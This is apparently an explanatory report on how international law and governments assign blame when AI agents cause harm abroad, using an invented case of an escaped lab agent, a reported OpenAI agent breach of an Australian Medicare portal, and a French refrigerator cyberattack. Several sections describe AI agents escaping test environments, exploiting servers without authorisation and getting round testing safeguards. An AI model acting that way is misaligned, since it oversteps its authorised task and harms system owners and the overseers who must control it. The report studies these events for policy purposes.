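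The useful comparison is between the Chinese and British laboratories when the logs show an accident. If people want harsher treatment for the Chinese laboratory mainly because they suspect it meant harm, convincing evidence of an accident should remove most of the difference. If the difference remains even though respondents say they believe the logs, they are punishing the country for something other than the incident, and better evidence about the agent would do little to calm them.

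Such a study would have to be large. Suppose half of one group and 40% of another support sanctions. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter needs about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point gap. Testing whether the gap between China and Britain is ten points wider after an attack than after an accident requires four groups of nearly 800 people, because each group adds its own random error. A study with three countries and three kinds of intent would have nine groups and need about 7,000 respondents, more than three times as many as Jardine and his co-authors surveyed.

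Showing each person several versions would be cheaper but could distort the answers, because someone who reads about a Chinese laboratory and then a British one may guess the study's purpose and give matching answers to seem fair. It would be better to save money by dropping the reckless version and the domestic laboratory, which cuts the number of participants to a little over 3,000. The savings could pay for versions in which criminals of unknown nationality run a model that a Chinese company built, to show whether the developer's nationality alone is enough for people to blame a state.

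## When is a state legally responsible for a private company's technology?

International law doesn't hold a state responsible for harm done by an AI model simply because a company from that country built it, though people may still blame the government. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, explains that the law avoids making states answer for everything their citizens and companies do, partly because people often act on their own account and not because a public authority prompted them to.

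A government harmed by a foreign company's technology therefore needs a more specific argument. It can try to show that the company's act legally counts as an act of its home state. It can argue that the home state failed in its own duty to prevent the harm. Or it can rely on a treaty that requires payment without proof of fault, if one exists.

An invented case illustrates the limits of each argument. Ferrant, a private laboratory in Brask, is testing an AI agent that finds flaws in software. On a Monday the agent escapes from its test environment, enters the computers of Arden's public hospitals and starts deleting records. Ferrant warns Brask's cyber-security agency on Wednesday, but the agency does nothing, and Ferrant cannot stop the agent until Friday. Nobody dies. The hospitals spend $20 million on recovery, including $8 million on damage done after the agency received the warning.

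### When a company's act counts as the state's

The commission set out the general rules in 2001. The rules are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states because states follow it as law. Under Article 2 of the Centre for International Law's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), conduct is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to a state and breaks one of that state's international obligations.

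The conduct of state organs, such as courts, armies and town councils, always counts as the state's own, whatever the organ's rank (Article 4). A company's conduct also counts if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity (Article 5). A private firm that runs a prison is a standard example. If Brask's parliament had authorised Ferrant to police the country's networks, and the agent had escaped during that work, Brask could be responsible.

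A state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards, by acknowledging and adopting it (Article 11). In the case over the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, although it faulted Iran for failing to protect the building. It ruled that the occupation became Iran's act once the country's leaders endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. Brask would not adopt the intrusion if a minister merely praised Ferrant's engineers, but it probably would if its government ordered Ferrant to leave the agent running to extract concessions from Arden.

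Most arguments about private companies concern Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The main dispute is over how much control is enough. In 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for financing and supplying the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but not for the contras' abuses in general. To hold it responsible for those abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

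In 1999 the appeal judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. They asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. Providing money and equipment was not enough to meet this test, but also helping to plan and supervise the forces' general military operations could be. The commission points out that the tribunal was trying an individual and needed to know which laws of war applied, whereas the ICJ was deciding whether a state was responsible. In 2007 the ICJ kept to its stricter test of effective control. It found that the Srebrenica genocide was not Serbia's act, but that Serbia had broken its separate treaty duty to try to prevent it.

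The choice between these tests could matter if Brask's intelligence service had funded Ferrant and helped plan its research. That might amount to overall control, although the Tadić judges developed the test for organised armed groups and might not have extended it to a software company. Effective control would require proof that the service directed the operation against Arden's hospitals, and an agent that escapes by accident is unlikely to be under anyone's effective control.

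Responsibility is harder to settle when an agent does more than its operator asked. Article 7, which makes Brask responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders, does not cover contractors without governmental authority. According to the commission, a state that gives private people lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. If they exceed those instructions, lawyers ask whether the extra act was "really incidental to the mission" or clearly beyond it.

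Suppose that Brask had hired Ferrant to test the defences of Brask's own hospitals, and the agent had crossed into Arden's network by mistake. Brask would argue that the intrusion was unrelated to the job, while Arden would argue that such an agent can be expected to cross into connected networks. Lawyers wrote the rule with human auxiliaries in mind, and it gives little guidance on tools that choose their own steps.

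State ownership alone does not make a state responsible for a company's conduct. The commission cites an American company's claim that Iran's state-owned oil company had seized its property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no evidence that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. Other tribunals held the state responsible when it had used its control of a company to achieve a particular result. A licence, a research grant or a tax break for a private laboratory is weaker evidence than ownership, so on the facts of the case, the intrusion was not Brask's act.

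Even if it had been, Arden would need to name the obligation Brask had broken. Britain has said since 2018 that there is no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means, although it accepts that coercive intervention in another state's affairs is unlawful. Many other governments believe such a rule exists, and deleting hospital records would be one of the clearer breaches.

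### When the state should have stopped it

A state may be responsible for failing to prevent a harmful act that it did not commit. In 1923 attackers in Greece killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking the Greek-Albanian border. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or to pursue the criminals. Lawyers now call the duty to take such measures due diligence.

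The best-known case about a private company concerns a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged land in Washington State. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) reproduces the 1935 agreement in which Canada accepted responsibility. Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932 and agreed that three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian, would decide the rest.

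In 1938 the arbitrators awarded another $78,000 for damage up to 1937, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. They still lacked good enough data to set permanent limits on the smelter, so scientists spent more than two years tracking its smoke with recorders, balloons and aircraft. The final award in 1941 held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". It also set controls on the smelter's operation.

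The Trail Smelter case is limited evidence that states must pay for private pollution, though lawyers often cite it as proof. Canada had agreed in advance to pay for past damage, and the arbitrators took much of their reasoning from US Supreme Court cases between American states, as the agreement allowed. They did add that, apart from the agreement, Canada had a duty to ensure that the smelter's conduct complied with Canada's international obligations.

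The Corfu Channel case shows that a court can infer what a state knew even when the state denies it. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the ICJ held that nobody could have laid them without Albania noticing, and that Albania should have warned approaching ships. The judges would not presume that a government knows about everything on its territory, but they let Britain rely on inference because outsiders can't freely collect evidence there.

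That helps a victim like Arden, because the records of what Brask's agency knew are in Brask. But the ICJ also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission, which it had done partly to secure evidence. If Arden broke into computers in Brask to copy the agency's emails, Brask could make a similar complaint.

Due diligence requires effort, so a state can meet its duty even if harm occurs. In 2010 the ICJ decided a dispute over a pulp mill that a Finnish company had built in Uruguay, on a river shared with Argentina. The court said that a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance" over both public and private operators. It must also assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border. Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly before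 authorising the mill, but Argentina did not prove that Uruguay had unlawfully let the mill pollute the river. Argentina asked for the mill's removal but received only a declaration that Uruguay had broken the rules on notification.

The ICJ applied the duty more widely in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The judges unanimously agreed that states must use due diligence to protect the climate, including by regulating private companies, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on States' climate-related obligations* explains that a state's failure to regulate emissions may itself be a wrongful act, so a claimant need not show that the state controlled the polluter. The opinion is not binding but carries great authority.

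The climate opinion also described these duties as owed to the international community as a whole (Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*). Under the 2001 articles, even states that have suffered no special injury can therefore demand that a breach stop. It is an open question whether a duty to control AI laboratories would be owed in the same way.

The law is unsettled on whether due diligence even applies to harm done through computer networks. The commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities with "physical consequences", such as fumes or floods. The Netherlands says that due diligence binds states in cyberspace, while Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule. According to an article on the website Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow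 companies to develop and deploy AI agents, and this duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse.

If the duty applies, Brask's weakest point is the period after Wednesday, when its agency had a specific warning and did nothing. Arden could also argue that Brask should have required Ferrant to build better barriers, but that is harder to prove because it depends on what a careful government would have expected. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, which depends on whether the harm would have happened anyway, from legal causation, which depends partly on whether it was foreseeable. Before July 2026, Brask could have said that such an escape was far-fetched. That argument would be much weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. A public report on one country's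 accident can therefore raise the standard of care for other countries with similar laboratories.

### Paying without proof of fault

Governments have sometimes agreed in advance that victims should not have to prove carelessness. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which Canada invoked in its claim over the Soviet satellite, a state is liable even when a private company launches from its territory. Article 55 of the 2001 articles allows such a treaty to override the ordinary rule that a company's act is not the state's.

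The Soviet nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 broke up in January 1978. In its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada complained that Moscow gave no warning and was slow to answer questions. Debris fell in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, and some fragments were lethally radioactive. The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost about C$13.97 million.

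Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, less than half of the total cost. *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, explains that Canada left out wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and did not ask for interest. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of the total cost. It did not expressly admit liability in the settlement.

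Canada had to show where the debris came from, which Soviet officials had admitted, and what it cost to remove, but it did not have to argue about how well Soviet engineers had designed the satellite. Because the debris had injured nobody and the main expense was the clean-up, Canada's lawyers also had to argue that radioactive fragments which made land unfit for use were "damage to property". Arden would face a similar argument over whether deleted records count as damage.

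Canada and the Soviet Union settled the Cosmos 954 claim soon after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan and Canada had joined the boycott of the Moscow Olympics, so rivalry need not prevent payment when a treaty already establishes who is liable. But the evidence is thin, because LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* notes that this was the only case up to 2005 in which the convention's liability rules had been applied. The amount was also small enough for Moscow to pay without much difficulty.

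The Paris and Vienna conventions, which the Soviet Union had not joined at the time of Chernobyl, make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident instead of the government. The operator must compensate victims up to a limit and carry insurance or other financial cover. Victims generally can't sue the company that designed the reactor, and must normally bring their claims in the country where the accident happened. Under the Vienna convention, the state must make up any shortfall in the operator's cover, up to the limit.

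### What AI treaties cover

No treaty of either kind exists for AI. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Countries outside Europe can join the convention, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it.

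The convention requires governments to ensure that they, and companies acting for them, respect human rights when using AI. For other companies' use of AI, each government need only address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and may choose how. People whose rights an AI system violates must have an effective remedy.

The convention excludes defence and lets governments exclude their national security activities. It also excludes research on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Ferrant's test may fall under that exception because it interrupted people's medical care. But the convention has no rule on compensation between states and creates no court. It leaves governments to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

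In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that was meant to make it easier to sue over AI. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market from December 2026, will cover software and require no proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim under them, so they would not help a hospital. A company also has a defence if it never put the product on the market, which might protect Ferrant because it was still testing its agent.

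In August 2025, the UN General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither can award compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), an academic paper, argues that cross-border harm is built into AI supply chains and that liability rules confined to one country's territory will increasingly fail victims. It looks for models in nuclear liability, environmental law and vaccine injury schemes, which can pay injured people from a common fund without finding anyone at fault.

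A common fund would suit harms whose source nobody can trace, but it is hard to decide what the fund should cover. Satellites and reactors are few and governments know where they are, whereas AI systems run on countless machines and can cause harms ranging from bad advice to a disabled hospital. The states with the largest AI companies would also pay the most under a scheme modelled on the space convention, so they have the least reason to join it.

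### What the victim could claim

The table applies these rules to Ferrant's agent. It assumes that Arden can prove where the agent came from, which in practice might be the hardest part.

| Basis of claim | Who would pay | What Arden must prove | Most it could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act was Brask's own | Brask | Instruction, direction, control or later adoption, and a broken obligation | Nothing on these facts |
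| Due diligence | Brask | That the duty applies, and that reasonable action would have prevented the damage | $8 million for ignoring the warning, or $20 million if Brask should have prevented the escape |
| A treaty like the space convention | Brask | That the agent came from Brask and caused the damage | $20 million, but no such treaty exists |
| A treaty like the nuclear conventions | Ferrant or its insurer | That Ferrant ran the agent and it caused the damage | $20 million or the treaty's limit, but no such treaty exists |
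| An ordinary lawsuit | Ferrant | Whatever national law requires, often carelessness | $20 million, if Ferrant can pay |

If Brask is responsible, it owes full reparation. Money is the most likely form, but Arden could also ask for help in restoring the records and for an apology, though not one that humiliates Brask. Compensation would fall if the hospitals had carelessly left a known flaw unrepaired. Because the hospitals are public, Arden has suffered the injury directly. If they were private, Brask could argue that they must first use any effective remedy in Brask's courts, though lawyers dispute whether that rule applies to victims who never chose to deal with the foreign state. Arden would still need Brask's consent to bring the case before an international court.

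A lawsuit against Ferrant is the most practical option. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that an AI agent is not a legal person, so liability has to fall on a human or a company. In the United States, the company that created the agent is the most obvious defendant, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. But the main federal law on computer intrusion requires intent, and no court has decided how to determine intent when a program intrudes without human direction.

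Ferrant would probably argue that it had taken reasonable precautions and could not have foreseen what the agent did. In California it could not escape liability by blaming the AI, though it could argue that others shared responsibility (Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026)). Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should pay only if they were careless or for any harm their agents cause (strict liability). The answer matters to foreign victims because strict liability in Brask's law would give Arden much of what a treaty would, without Arden having to accuse Brask's government.

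### Could Arden retaliate lawfully?

Arden may always respond with retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful. For example, it can generally stop buying Ferrant's products or refuse visas to Ferrant's directors, unless a treaty forbids this. Countermeasures, such as suspending an agreement that gives Brask's airlines landing rights, require a wrongful act by Brask itself, so Arden cannot justify them if its only complaint is about Ferrant.

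The agency's inaction after Wednesday gives Arden its best argument, if the duty of due diligence applies. Before taking countermeasures, Arden must call on Brask to meet its obligations, give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, although it may act at once if its rights would otherwise be lost. Because countermeasures must be proportionate, Arden may not respond to a neglected warning as though Brask's army had attacked the hospitals.

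The purpose of the measures must also be to make Brask comply, not to punish it. They must end once Brask has paid what it owes and given any assurances that the circumstances require. They must also stop if the harm has ceased and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both sides. If Brask turns out to have broken no obligation, Arden will have broken one itself. Jardine, Porter and Shandler estimated that the American public would support retaliation when the government is 60% sure of its facts, but a government that retaliated with only that much certainty would be taking a considerable legal risk.

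The 2001 articles leave open whether Arden's allies could also take countermeasures. The allies could certainly take part in unfriendly but lawful acts, and the coordinated sanctions that followed NotPetya show that governments don't always wait for a court to decide who was responsible.

During the attack, Arden may want to break into Ferrant's servers and shut the agent down. It could justify this as an urgent countermeasure only if Brask had done wrong, but it might plead necessity under Article 25 even if Brask had not. The intrusion would have to be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously damage an essential interest of Brask. On Tuesday the plea would probably fail, because Arden could have telephoned Ferrant. By Thursday, if neither Ferrant nor Brask had responded and patients were in danger, it would be much stronger.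 Arden might still have to pay for any damage it did to Ferrant's other customers.

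## How did governments react when an American company's AI did harm abroad?

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. The case closely resembled the invented one of Ferrant and Arden, though the damage was far smaller. Australian ministers blamed OpenAI, called the harm minor, and did not publicly accuse the American government of anything.

### The breach and the late warning

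The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read some of the program's files and settings, then created a small test file and read it back. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

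OpenAI found the breach while checking billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its inbox for security tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day and opened the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived. The email reported a "security vulnerability", which may explain why nobody rushed it to a minister.

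Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September to discuss working together on AI models (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks by then, but Altman may not have.

### Where ministers put the blame

In New York on 23 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach after a phone call with Altman. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

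Ministers were much milder about the harm. The agent had accessed spending statistics but no patient records. Marles compared the data to something behind a low fence, which the agent had climbed without being asked. He called the impact "relatively minor" and the delay "utterly unacceptable", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Two days after the announcement, Albanese said the breach was not malicious.

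He could say so largely because OpenAI had shared the flaw its agent used and given officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until that briefing. Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. As after Chernobyl, the accused party supplied most of the evidence, late but in time to shape the official response.

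Australia could also have made a due diligence argument against the United States, that a careful government would have required stronger barriers around such tests. Marles probably came closest of any minister to saying this in public when he called the breach a warning about technology "being developed without safeguards", but he did not say who was responsible for requiring them.

### From a rebuke to a law for everyone

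Albanese set up a taskforce, led by his department, to find out whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether the law needed changing. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised its own Australian taskforce, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

On 6 October a parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, his chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology. Kwon said OpenAI's staff had sent the email to their technical counterparts instead of to ministers because they saw the breach as a technical matter (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The Australian government saw it as a foreign company's intrusion into its systems.

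Kwon said OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had recently told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. He also supported a legal duty to report. Anthropic's witness told the same inquiry that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia.

The government accepted all 18 of its review's recommendations on 10 November. It plans to create a safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties", and a law, due in parliament in 2027, requiring AI companies to report incidents quickly and allow independent checks of their models. One recommendation is to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After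 OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government has not published the review's findings, so outsiders cannot see how well the evidence supports the recommendations.

OpenAI has not been punished. Albanese had said in September that the inquiry would consider criminal charges. In November the federal police said that nobody had formally reported a crime and that they had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had complained that Australia would prosecute humans who did such hacking.

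The breach made it easier to win support for these rules, but the push for them began earlier. Albanese had committed his government to national AI standards in July, two months before he knew about the breach. In a Lowy Institute poll in June, 64% of Australians already thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The breach seems to have added the emphasis on fast reporting, since the government complained mainly about lateness.

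### The quarrel with Washington over technology

Australia and the United States were already at odds over technology rules. The Trump administration resented Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its levies on platforms that carry Australian news. It called a plan to make companies responsible for users' safety "censorship", according to a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE. The experts who expected Australia to take a tougher line after the breach also expected this change to strain relations further. Henry Fraser, who studies technology law at Queensland University of Technology, thought the Australian government either did not foresee an American backlash or had decided that domestic worries about AI mattered more.

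This gave Australia a reason to keep the United States government out of its complaint. Any Australian AI law will mainly affect American companies, and Australia can defend it more easily as a rule for everyone than as a response to an American offence. Australia also wants investment from these companies. OpenAI is a partner in a planned 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, and Anthropic has a local partner for a much larger one in Queensland. Both projects need government approval, so Australia can put pressure on the companies without involving Washington.

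Nationality came up more openly in another dispute, over copyright. AI companies want Australia to relax its laws so that they can train models on books and music. The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* quotes Annabelle Herd, who heads the recording industry's association, telling the inquiry that nothing was "less sovereign" than rewriting laws "to suit foreign commercial interests". Her members stood to lose income to foreign firms, whereas the Medicare breach had cost Australians very little.

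### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September, two days before announcing the breach, Albanese joined an appeal begun by President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at its launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. In the appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

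The call is not binding and does not define the thresholds. It names no company or country, and mentions only that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, were not on the launch list, and neither were Britain and France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Stubb preferred a body like the IAEA within the United Nations, but was willing to consider other forms so that nobody would reject the idea just because of its link to the UN.

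Those words fit the Medicare breach, but the founders cited the attack on Hugging Face to show why the matter was urgent, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays reporting by Politico. The breach therefore did not cause the call. It is less clear whether it caused Australia to sign, because the prime minister's office had learned of it about two days earlier. Pearlman writes that the government used the breach to bolster its case for joining, and Albanese told the General Assembly on 24 September that it showed the need for standards. Given the policy he had announced in July, he would probably have signed anyway.

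### Canada's mild reaction and California's lawsuit

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed the same call nine days before Transluce published its findings about the attempts on Library and Archives Canada, so he cannot have been responding to them. Canada's only known reaction to the findings was a statement from its cyber centre that it had found no successful intrusion. Canadian ministers had less to be angry about than Australian ones, since the attempts had failed and their source was uncertain.

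The harshest official accusation against OpenAI came from its home state, California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the community. American states have made the same claim against opioid makers. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (YAC News, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly reported 27 such incidents. California is seeking a court order to end the nuisance, repayment of gains, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

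The complaint, which the court has yet to test, alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings for six weeks before the July attack. Counting back from 11 July, that period began around the end of May, so it includes the Medicare breach in Australia. If California can prove this allegation, the breach will look more reckless than Australian ministers have described it.

Bonta has no foreign relations to protect, and he can demand documents from a company in his state. He also cannot treat OpenAI's nationality as a sign of hostile intent. His suit shows how severely an official may judge the same company's conduct when rivalry between states is not a factor.

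### British Petroleum and Union Carbide

A company's nationality has affected public anger before. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. BP, which is based in London, operated the well. It had stopped calling itself British Petroleum more than a decade earlier, after merging with the American oil company Amoco, but American politicians and officials used the old name. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, complained of "anti-British rhetoric". President Obama assured David Cameron, the British prime minister, that American frustration had nothing to do with national identity.

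The remedies support Obama's assurance better than the rhetoric does. BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, and the American government paused deep-water drilling by every company, whatever its nationality. In 2014 an American judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to the rig's Swiss-based owner, Transocean, and 3% to Halliburton, an American contractor. Nobody tried to make Britain pay, and American authorities had no need to, because the oil had spilled off their own coast and BP had substantial property and business in the United States.

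India had much less power over Union Carbide. On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by the American company's Indian subsidiary. Official counts of the dead eventually passed 5,000, and campaigners' estimates are several times higher. Indian police arrested Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, when he flew in. They released him on bail, and he left the country. India sued the company in New York, but in 1986 the judge ruled that the case belonged in Indian courts. India claimed $3.3 billion there and settled in 1989 for $470 million.

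The Indian government had directed its claims at the company. Indians were angry at the United States government mainly because it protected Anderson, whom it refused to extradite in 2004. In June 2010, when an Indian court gave seven former managers of the plant two-year sentences, Indians compared their treatment with the billions Obama was demanding from BP.

These cases suggest that Australians who now blame OpenAI for carelessness might also blame the American government if it threatened tariffs to protect American AI companies from the law planned for 2027. Australian ministers have had no reason to blame Washington while OpenAI has apologised, sent executives and accepted new rules. The comparison is loose, because the Bhopal gas leak killed thousands of people and the Medicare breach hurt no one.

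### If the agent had been Chinese

The following is conjecture. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou had been testing the same agent, the agent had broken into the same portal on the same morning, and the laboratory had sent the same email in September.

The same incident would look worse if the company were Chinese. An intruder that reads a server's settings and leaves a test file could be an AI agent looking for statistics or a spy checking whether he can come back. Australians took OpenAI's silence for bad judgment, but from a Chinese company it would look like concealment. A Chinese company might also be unable to give a briefing like OpenAI's, because Chinese law forbids companies to hand data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. Even with approval, Australian officials would wonder what Beijing had removed.

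Australia's past conduct supports the same conclusion. The government ordered DeepSeek removed from its devices without any known attack, but after an OpenAI agent's intrusion, ministers announced rules for all AI companies. The Americans in Jardine, Porter and Shandler's experiment were also harsher toward China than toward England. Australians may differ, but their government has publicly blamed Chinese state hackers before, so many would start with a similar suspicion.

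There are also reasons to expect restraint. China is Australia's largest trading partner, and Albanese's government has spent years repairing relations after China imposed barley tariffs and other trade restrictions in 2020. The government could have asked Beijing for an explanation in private and left the accusations to the opposition and the newspapers. The data would have been no more sensitive. In the earlier cases, governments did not impose sanctions over clear accidents.

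If the company had been Chinese, Australia would probably have barred its products from government systems, and perhaps from critical infrastructure, on national security grounds. Intelligence officials would have played a larger part, and ministers would have found it hard to call the breach "minor" on the first day. Sanctions against the Chinese state seem unlikely for an intrusion that stole no personal data and destroyed nothing. But the company might have feared this reaction and never sent the email reporting the breach. Australia's own agencies had not noticed the intruder, so the government might then never have known about it.

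## How does a model's Chinese origin change the blame?

On 12 November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that hackers had used a Chinese AI model to attack refrigerators in French supermarkets. Three days earlier, France had accused Iran of the same attack. Both claims could be true, since Iranian hackers could have used a Chinese model. France published evidence and announced measures against Iran, but Bessent gave no public evidence and used his claim mainly to argue that Chinese AI is dangerous.

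### The attack on the refrigerators

On the night of 11 to 12 October, attackers took remote control of refrigeration systems at about 700 French businesses, most of them supermarkets. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, and shops had to throw away fresh and frozen food. The Intermarché chain reported losing tens of millions of euros in a day, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). At least 15 fires broke out. The attackers also targeted equipment at some small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026).

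The attack seems to have needed little skill. Danfoss, the Danish company whose software ran the refrigerators, said many of the units had outdated software or were too old to receive updates. The day after the attack, Reuters found at least 4,500 Danfoss control pages visible on the open internet, though not all were necessarily vulnerable (The Korea Times, *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility*, 2026). Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cyber-security agency, told the Senate that elementary security failings were to blame (Lausson, *Des « défauts de sécurisation élémentaires »*, 2026).

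Ken Munro of the British security firm Pen Test Partners thought the culprits could easily be "kids messing around", and asked why a state would attack only some French fridges. If France is right about Iran, he read too much into how easy the attack was, because states also use easy methods when they work.

The attack on the French blood service came three weeks later and may be unrelated. On the night of 1 to 2 November, somebody tampered with the systems of a contractor that maintains the service's cold rooms and set equipment meant to stay at -30°C to heat to 110°C. The alarms worked and the service lost no blood products, according to Clubic's *Des hackers de la honte ont réglé des chambres de l'Établissement français*, which found no evidence at that point linking the two attacks. At about the same time, similar attacks hit more than 100 shops elsewhere in Europe. UA.News' *Health ISAC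 warns medical facilities after attack on French blood bank* reports that two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility for attacks in Europe.

### France's case against Iran

On 9 November French officials named Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, as the attacker of the supermarkets. They had linked the unit to the computers used in the sabotage, matched the intrusion to its earlier hacks and found traces of Farsi, according to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*. An impostor could easily plant a few words of Farsi. The link to the computers is better evidence, because the same machines had earlier been used to look for industrial equipment made by Schneider Electric. A propaganda outlet associated with the unit also publicised the attack on 13 October, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les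 frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026).

Microsoft had privately reached the same conclusion at least two weeks before the announcement, according to people who spoke to Reuters. This supports the French finding, but less strongly because the two may have relied on some of the same evidence. The government accused Iran minutes after Reuters revealed that investigators suspected it. The leak may have hurried the announcement, but France had a detailed report ready, with photographs of the suspects. France took four weeks to name a state, while Britain and the United States took more than seven months after NotPetya.

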